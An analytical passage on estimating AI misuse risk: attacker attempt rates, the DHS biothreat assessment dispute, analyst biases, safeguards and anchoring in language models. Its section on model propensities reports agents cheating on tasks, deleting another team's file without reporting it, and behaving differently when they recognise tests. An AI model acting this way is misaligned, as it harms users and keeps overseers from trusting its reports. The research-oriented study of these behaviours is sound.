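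For rarer crimes, arrests and failed plots are useful because they reveal intent without a successful attack. Two incomplete lists of plots can also give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose the police know of 20 plots, AI companies know of 10, and 4 are on both lists. The police then know of 40% of the plots on the companies' list. If they know of the same share of all plots, there were about 50. This is probably too low, because companies pass some cases to the police, which makes the lists overlap more, and because the most careful plotters may be on neither list.

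AI companies can see some attempts as they happen, which gives them evidence that the police lack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases.

Misuse reports mostly describe individual cases, however, and a simple count of banned accounts can mislead. Suppose a company bans 40 accounts for seeking help with weapons in one quarter and 80 in the next. Over the same period, it grows from 500 million users to 800 million, and the share of such accounts it catches rises from 50% to 80%. The estimated number of accounts seeking help rises from 80 to 100, but the rate falls from 0.16 to 0.125 per million users. Some of the people using these accounts may be curious students or security researchers. The company also cannot observe people who run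 a downloaded model on their own computers.

Analysts can use such counts to score short-term forecasts of attempts. The exploit prediction system EPSS shows that forecasts of attackers' behaviour can be accurate when there are enough data. But someone who predicts next month's fraud well may be no better than anyone else at predicting bioterrorism, so a good record on common crimes only weakly supports an estimate about rare ones.

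### The dispute over terrorists' choices

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents with an event tree, the method that the Reactor Safety Study had used for accidents. Experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until the Department had corrected the faults.

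The council's committee objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. It wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would calculate it from the terrorist's aims, his resources and what he can see of the defences. The committee also advised dropping the stage of the event tree that estimated how often groups would start an attack. Without that stage, the Department could still compare biological attacks with one another, but it would have no estimate of how often to expect them. This advice is in tension with the committee's own view that officials need some sense of how large the probabilities are.

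The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out several alternatives. In one, the defender first chooses what to invest in, such as a stock of vaccine. The attacker sees this and picks the most damaging attack within his means. The defender then uses what she bought to limit the damage. The best investment is the one that leaves the least damage after the worst such attack.

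This method puts the military planners' rule into mathematical form. It needs no attempt rate, but it assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. For al-Qaeda, the committee could cite a captured training manual as evidence of this aim. If the attacker wants something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts, so the assumption is cautious for choosing defences. The assumption would be a poor basis for estimating the harm from extortion, since criminals who want a ransom have little reason to destroy a firm that might pay.

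Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions, arguing that every probability depends on what the estimator knows and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this way. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker avoids the top two because he expects strong defences, and the bottom two because they seem too difficult, he will choose the third and the ranking will be wrong. If he instead chooses the top-ranked attack because he takes it to be the most likely to succeed, the ranking will be right even if the experts drew it at random.

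Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, so she might spend everything on B. But suppose that he can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, and protecting against both would save 576,000:

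0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Ezell and colleagues suggested that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating probabilities. In a separate rejoinder, Brown and Cox warn that this may be worse than useless when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

Even a long record of attacks can mislead a defender about what will happen if she changes her defences. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented figures for 2,111 attacks:

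| Attackers | Successful attacks by method A | Successful attacks by method B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less proficient | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A defender who sees only the totals will protect against method A. But method B works better for both groups, and looks weak only because less proficient attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. If her defences led everyone to switch to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%.

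These examples give strong reason not to assume that attackers will behave as before once defenders have acted, but they do not show that forecasts of attacks are untestable. In the last example, the defender would learn from the rise in successful attacks that she had been wrong.

Brown and Cox also say that eliciting probabilities from experts is "not science", because the experts disagree and nobody can reproduce their assessments independently. But one can score a forecast without reproducing the reasoning behind it. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political judgement as evidence that experts predict the actions of nations, combatants and leaders slightly worse than random guesses would. That is a good reason to distrust an expert's estimate of the attempt rate. But Tetlock found this by comparing experts' forecasts with events, so at least some forecasts of what people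 will do are testable.

Attackers can react to capability results too. If a company announces that its new model is excellent at finding software flaws, criminals may try the model as a result. An analyst who considers only the score would miss the attempts that the announcement encouraged.

### Measuring the propensities of AI models

Researchers already measure some propensities of AI models in repeated tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times. In one case, it asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

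In the results from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If two models were equally capable and had equally many opportunities to do harm, but differed this much in how often they tried, the expected harm from one would be nearly 80 times that from the other, and a capability test would not reveal the difference. Rates can also differ a lot between models from the same company. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so an analyst can't safely reuse an old model's rate for a new one.

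The damage from the cheating still depends partly on capability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. It treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stayed constant, since more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

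Deleting a colleague's file is also very different from helping to kill people. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that the two are connected. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But to convert a cheating rate of 4% into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would still have to make a judgement similar to the one that connects a hacking score with the number of criminals.

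A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. In 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic said that the model had often stated it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

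*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more widely, a low cheating rate could partly reflect how well a model recognises tests, and comparing an older model with a newer one would exaggerate the improvement.

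Anthropic's audits suggest that models are recognizing tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that an automated judge found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for this effect.

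Models do not always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured.

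Records of real use avoid this problem but have others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' public reports of 3,607 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents, and rates 121 of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an analyst can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from them without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. AI companies could calculate one from their own logs, as Hsu and Arnesen did for some safety decisions.

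Very rare behaviour is hard to measure here too, but less so than in bioterrorism, because a developer can repeat a task many times and nobody can rerun a year of human history. To be 95% confident that a model does something harmful in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million independent runs without a single case, which is expensive but possible for short tasks. If the model recognised the runs as tests, however, the developer would still not know how it behaves when it thinks the task is real.

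## Safeguards against overweighting measured capability

Most of the proposed safeguards change when an analyst looks at a capability score, whom the analyst asks about attackers, or how the analyst records the answers. Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on AI risk estimates, so the evidence comes from experiments on other subjects and from weaknesses in existing estimates.

### Before anyone sees the score

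An analyst can guard against omission neglect by writing out the whole path to harm before she opens the test results. She names an attacker, a target and a method, lists each step needed between the decision to attack and the final damage, and then checks which steps the tests cover. The SaferAI team worked in roughly this order, although *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that they had already picked the scenarios partly by which AI capabilities they expected to matter.

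The fault-tree experiments suggest that people give missing causes too little weight, and writing the path first helps only if the analyst thinks of those causes. The analyst should therefore add a line, which engineers call a leak term, for routes nobody has listed. The SaferAI team acknowledged the leak term's importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Benchmark designers could also help by documenting what their tests leave out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found only 72 were explicit about their coverage.

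This safeguard takes a few days of work with someone who knows how such attacks happen. It can fail if that person splits the path into too many steps. Readers tend to give a cause more weight when it is split across several lines, and experts estimating very narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined estimates would not correspond to any real attack.

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people who have not seen the model's test score estimate attempts and defences. They work from crime records and knowledge of the targets, while a second group judges the probability of success from the tests. But a better model may give criminals reason to attack more often, and the first group would miss this if it knew nothing about the model. The analyst can therefore ask the first group conditional questions, such as how many attempts criminals would make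 if attacks succeeded twice as often, or half as often, and then use the answer that matches the test result.

A second group costs money, and in a small field its members may already have read about the new model. They can also anchor on other figures, such as last year's attempt rate.

### Presenting the factors in the same way

An analyst can guard against quantification fixation by expressing all factors as ranges or all of them in words. In the experiments on people, the bias appeared only when the formats differed. If a report gives the probability of success as 5% to 12% but describes intent as "moderate", she can quickly ask whoever wrote "moderate" for a range of attempts per year.

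Using words throughout would also remove the mismatch, but nobody could check later whether a "significant" increase had occurred. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers allow this check, because if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and consistent records show no change, that is strong evidence against the model. With ranges throughout, a guess looks the same as a finding from five years of police records unless each range has a note of its source beside it.

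An analyst can counter the streetlight effect by reporting which factor contributes most to the uncertainty in the total risk estimate. She fixes one factor at her best guess, recalculates the range, and repeats this for the others. If the factors are correlated, the result depends on the order in which she fixes them. Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

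Jackson and colleagues drew their proposals from a workshop of 22 experts, who considered this kind of analysis promising. They also suggested checking whether the ranking of factors stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. If the number of attempts ranks first every time, the next study should probably be about attempts. The calculation takes little work, but it relies on ranges that reflect how uncertain the experts are. If an expert says that criminals make between five and six attempts a year because she has never considered how wrong she might be, attempts will look unimportant and funding will go back into testing.

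### Structured group elicitation

The SaferAI team used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert makes a private estimate, the group discusses the answers, everyone revises privately, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. Experts give a range with each estimate to reduce overconfidence.

The protocol offers some protection against anchoring, because the first round is private and nobody starts from a senior colleague's number. It also offers some against omission neglect, because someone in the discussion may mention a cause that others forgot. It does nothing about the influence of material that every expert receives, such as the baseline values and benchmark tasks in the SaferAI questionnaire.

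The SaferAI study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the protocol improved the estimates. Discussion did bring the estimates closer together. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, analysed the same experts' answers and found that their measure of disagreement fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. The experts may have learned from one another or given way to the majority.

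One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the type of attack. Workshop participants suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted they would know enough to judge technical steps. Superforecasters may be better suited to estimating how often people attempt attacks, which requires less technical knowledge.

### Threat intelligence and a log of assumptions

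The main remedy for the streetlight effect is new evidence about attackers, which none of these methods produces. Participants in the workshop proposed a neutral centre where companies could share information about AI-related threats. One model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. A shared centre would also spread the cost of research that benefits every company but none wants to pay for alone. Participants also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith, and independent evaluators who do not sell services to the developers they audit.

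Its data would still have gaps. Incident reports often omit which tools the attackers used, and catalogues of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to find them. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, analysts will also find it harder to observe attacks made without AI, which they need for comparison.

Records of what users ask can provide some evidence quickly. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of sexual content requests, a sevenfold difference. Sexual content requests were also far more common, so by their formula a harmful response involving sexual content was about 800 times as likely in a random conversation. (Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure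 doesn't match the table's own inputs.) An analyst could treat requests for help with hacking in the same way, although such requests don't always lead to attacks.

A dated log of assumptions protects against anchoring on old figures and against updating the scores but nothing else. Each entry gives the assumption, its evidence, the analyst's confidence and the observation that would change it. The participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt updates, as well as the schedule, but they did not agree on how often to update. They suggested four triggers: a much more capable model, a new type of attack campaign, a new capability evaluation, or the failure of a core assumption. An analyst who watched only for the two capability triggers would still overweight measured capability.

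The log takes an afternoon to write, but it fails if the triggers are vague or if nobody is assigned to keep watching for them. The case for it is mostly common sense, though the published cyber models also show the need, since their "current" scores were badly out of date within a year.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 criminals steal patient records from small clinics and demand money to keep them private. Each makes five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $250,000, so the total is $10 million a year. A new AI model then solves 60% of a set of intrusion tasks, up from 30% for its predecessor.

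An analyst who has only the score doubles the probability of success. She also doubles the number of attempts and adds 100 criminals, because a better tool should attract more people.

With the safeguards, she first writes out the path and finds that a third of attempts begin with a phone call to a receptionist, which the test does not cover. If the success rate doubles only for the other two thirds, the average becomes 6.7%. Security staff who have not seen the score expect clinics to stop a quarter of these successes by updating their systems faster, which leaves 5%. Police analysts, who also have not seen the score, found no increase in the number of criminals after earlier models came out. They expect each criminal to make eight attempts if attacks become somewhat easier.

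| Factor | From the score alone | With safeguards (90% range) | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 300 | 200 (100 to 400) | 18% |
| Attempts per criminal a year | 10 | 8 (2.7 to 24) | 46% |
| Probability of success | 8% | 5% (2.5% to 10%) | 18% |
| Harm per success | $250,000 | $250,000 ($125,000 to $500,000) | 18% |
| Expected harm a year | $60 million | $20 million ($4 million to $100 million) | |

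The shares are based on the assumption that errors are independent and lognormal, as in the earlier calculations. They show that the next study should examine attempts. In her log entry for attempts, she could write that clinics report about a quarter of them, so she expects 33 reports a month, and that she will revise the figure if reports exceed 60 a month for three months.

The second total is lower only because of the evidence invented for this example. If the police had found that the number of criminals tripled after the last model, the safeguards would have raised the total. The first estimate is within the second one's range, so it could be close to the truth. Unlike the first analyst, the second can say where each number came from and what would change it.

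### Language models as simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz set up panels of five personas, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. In one test, each panel predicted an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points.

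Simulated panels' success at predicting benchmark scores concerns capability, which analysts can already measure. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the panels the SaferAI ransomware questions, the answers were close to the human experts' medians for probabilities but diverged for the number of attackers and attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases than the humans did with the more capable AI models, whereas the simulated experts in the original SaferAI study had given lower quantities than the humans. Because these differences ran in opposite directions, an analyst cannot correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Trusting a simulated panel's attempt rates because it predicts benchmark scores well would be another streetlight effect.

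The written reasons showed one case of anchoring. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. When asked about the size of the payment, four of the five personas in each panel started from $165,000, the product of those two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

Agreement within a simulated panel is also a poor sign of certainty. Personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The same persona run on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round disagreement and differences between models as signs of uncertainty. In the original SaferAI study, simulated experts varied less than human ones, which could reflect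 a lack of diversity rather than real agreement.

Some workshop participants objected that simulated experts lack validation, but there was also strong interest in testing them because human experts are so scarce. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since a language model is estimating the danger of systems like itself. Its clear advantage is that an analyst can run the same simulated expert with and without the capability score and compare the attempt rates, whereas a human expert who has seen the score can't forget it.

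### Anchoring in language models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on up to 100 questions each. Some questions followed an irrelevant number, such as a question about a pelican's weight that came after a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114. Anchors clearly affected 22% to 61% of answers, depending on the model. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had the lowest rates.

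In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4, seven models gave lower grades, by up to 0.7 points. Calling the text a revision may have caused part of the drop.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied how much reasoning models did before making management decisions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. These are the main results for each remedy:

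| Remedy | Study | Effect on anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think carefully | Huang and colleagues | Slightly more in both models tested |
| A second chance to revise | Huang and colleagues | More in both models |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | Huang and colleagues | Affected questions fell from 35% to 25% in one model, no improvement in the other |
| Step-by-step analysis | Kapetanovic and colleagues | Shift in grades grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points on one task |
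| Warning to ignore the earlier judgement | Kapetanovic and colleagues | No help with grades, but prevented a loss of accuracy when sorting messages into categories |
| More reasoning | Kraishan | No reliable change |
| Restating the numbers before answering | Kraishan | Slightly less on all five test items, possibly by chance |
| Five weighted estimates | Jhang | Much less in Qwen3-8B, more in gpt-oss-120b |

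The findings on reasoning seem to conflict, but Huang and colleagues compared different models, so the reasoning models may have resisted anchors for other reasons. Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning within the same model, which is a better test of the effect of reasoning, but used only five anchoring items.

Numbers that the prompt described as random hardly affected two newer models in Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the questions had factual answers, and Jhang's screening indicated that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of them. A model doesn't need an anchor when it can already answer the question, so the result may not extend to estimates of next year's attempt rate, which nobody knows.

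The same remedy can help one model and harm another, so an analyst would have to test it on the model and task she plans to use. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* that later training changes which internal pathways matter most for anchoring, which may explain why the remedy's effect varies. Leaving the score out of the prompt avoids the problem, and Kapetanovic and colleagues call this the direct safeguard when the task allows it.

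### An experiment on risk analysts

No published experiment appears to have yet varied whether AI risk analysts see a capability score. The closest is a small check in which the SaferAI team asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which the team had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He challenged all three. This shows that one careful reviewer noticed false figures, but someone who rejects a wrong number may still keep their own estimate too close to a plausible one.

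An experiment could give every analyst the same file on an invented type of attack, covering past cases, criminals' costs and the targets' defences. Researchers would randomly assign the analysts to three groups. The first would read that a new AI model solved 40 of 50 intrusion tasks, up from 20 for its predecessor. The second would read the same result in words, with a key that defines each phrase. The third would learn only that a new model exists. All three groups would estimate the number of attempts per criminal and how much defences will change.

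A difference between the groups with and without a score would not prove bias, because the score may be relevant. To separate the two, researchers could tell half of each group that criminals can't get access to the model. The estimates of attempts might look like this:

| Capability score | Criminals can use the model | Criminals cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 6 | 6 |
| In words | 9 | 6 |
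| As a number | 12 | 8 |

The rise from 6 to 9 could be legitimate, because a better tool gives criminals a reason to try more often. A rise for this reason should disappear when criminals can't use the tool. Analysts should also be able to explain it, for example by pointing to lower costs, and should expect a larger increase among criminals who lacked skill before. The rise from 9 to 12 would be an error, because both groups of analysts had the same information in different formats. The rise from 6 to 8 would suggest anchoring, unless the analysts doubted that criminals really lacked access. Estimates of defences should be read differently, because firms might use the model to protect themselves even if criminals can't use it.

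Recruitment would be the main difficulty. If individual estimates vary by a factor of 10 in either direction, researchers would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Six groups would require about 384 people, but only nine experts took part in the SaferAI study. Researchers could start with ordinary security staff, or ask each participant about several scenarios.

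### The charge of false precision

Some analysts would rather leave attempts out of a calculation than guess them, because a guess looks like a finding once it is multiplied by real data. The Reactor Safety Study had this problem when it compromised between two estimates that differed by a factor of a million. Participants in the workshop also doubted that current data justify more complex risk models, and warned that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy". Each added factor may also be correlated with all the others. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and analysts usually have to guess how strongly each pair is related.

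This is a good argument against splitting an attack into 20 steps, but a weaker one against including the attempt rate. An estimate of total harm depends on that rate even if the analyst leaves it out of her report.

Including a guess also makes an honest estimate less precise. Suppose an analyst knows the product of the other factors to within a factor of 2, but the number of attempts only to within a factor of 10. The total is then uncertain by a factor of about 11. If she claimed to know the number of attempts to within a factor of 1.5, the total would falsely appear accurate to within a factor of 2.2. She can avoid this false precision by reporting the wider range and explaining why it is wide.

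Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several simple risk models instead of perfecting one. If the models disagree about the total risk but all rank the same safeguard first, a company has good reason to start with that safeguard. Jackson and colleagues would accept rough estimates for setting priorities, but may require conservative upper bounds for enforcing a limit on risk. If even the upper bound is mostly guesswork, the company will have to choose its safeguards without an estimate of total risk, as developers who rely on capability thresholds already do. It can still publish the attempt rate it assumed when it set its threshold, so that others can challenge that assumption.
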